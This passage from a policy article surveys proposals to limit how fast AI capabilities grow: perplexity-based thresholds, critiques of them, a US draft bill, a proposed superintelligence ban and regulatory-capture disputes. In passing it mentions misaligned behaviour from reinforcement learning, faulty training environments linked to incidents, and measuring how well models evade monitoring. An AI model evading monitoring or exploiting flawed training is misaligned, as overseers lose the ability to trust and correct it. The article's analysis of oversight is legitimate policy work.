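Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that the limits should change as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, the main question would be whether people can monitor what the AI is doing.

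They suggest measuring ability partly by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text. This is the pretraining loss that OpenAI had just published, on a different scale. A limit on perplexity would slow pretraining progress whether it came from more chips, better algorithms or automated research. A METR employee quoted by Zvi, speaking personally, thought this made it much better than a limit on compute, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

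Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit:

- It misses reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. A limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable.
- Developers could game it. They could change the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
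- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company found evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

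Pachocki had already acknowledged some of the measure's weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. No model can reach a loss of zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. Mint's *Explained* reports that he warned that as models approach this minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of loss would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

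A new paradigm could make the measure almost useless. AlphaGo Zero predicted professional players' moves less accurately than a network trained on human games, but it played much better. Likewise, a brain-like AI might reason far better than an LLM but stay below the limit because it predicts text less well.

### Limits on the growth of ability

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Because these limits would apply to capability growth itself, they could in principle slow progress from any source. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could make it harder for them to hide a sudden advance.

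Most of its measures would start 18 months after becoming law. If they became law on the day a two-year takeoff began, three-quarters of the takeoff would be over before they applied. The evaluators would also have to be in the right company, and Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from a small group.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would also apply to brain-like AI, but governments would have the same trouble finding the people who broke it.

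### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that a leading company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. Sacks had made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025.

Anthropic could gain from a slowdown imposed on everyone, because each generation of models costs much more than the last and a slowdown could save it money without weakening its position. But UA.News quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok as replying that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as voters come to care about it. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies and put the strictest rules on companies like his own, though he hasn't said exactly where the cutoff would be.

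That exemption is the best answer to Sacks, but it would also apply to the small groups that worry Byrnes. A law that covered those groups too would burden thousands of harmless research projects and give Sacks a much stronger case.

### How much time could people buy?

Byrnes estimates that a deliberate slowdown would add months at best to the takeoff of brain-like AI. This assumes that one group keeps its algorithm secret. If the algorithm leaked, others could quickly finish building the AI, but keeping it secret would prevent outside researchers from checking the group's work or helping with it.

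His estimate doesn't apply to LLMs, which depend on large data centres and a small number of companies. Governments could plausibly slow those companies for longer than a few months if they agreed on rules and could check that everyone followed them.

A company acting alone can't safely wait longer than its lead. Leads shrink as progress speeds up, so a company that is a year ahead today might be able to wait only about five weeks once research is going ten times as fast.
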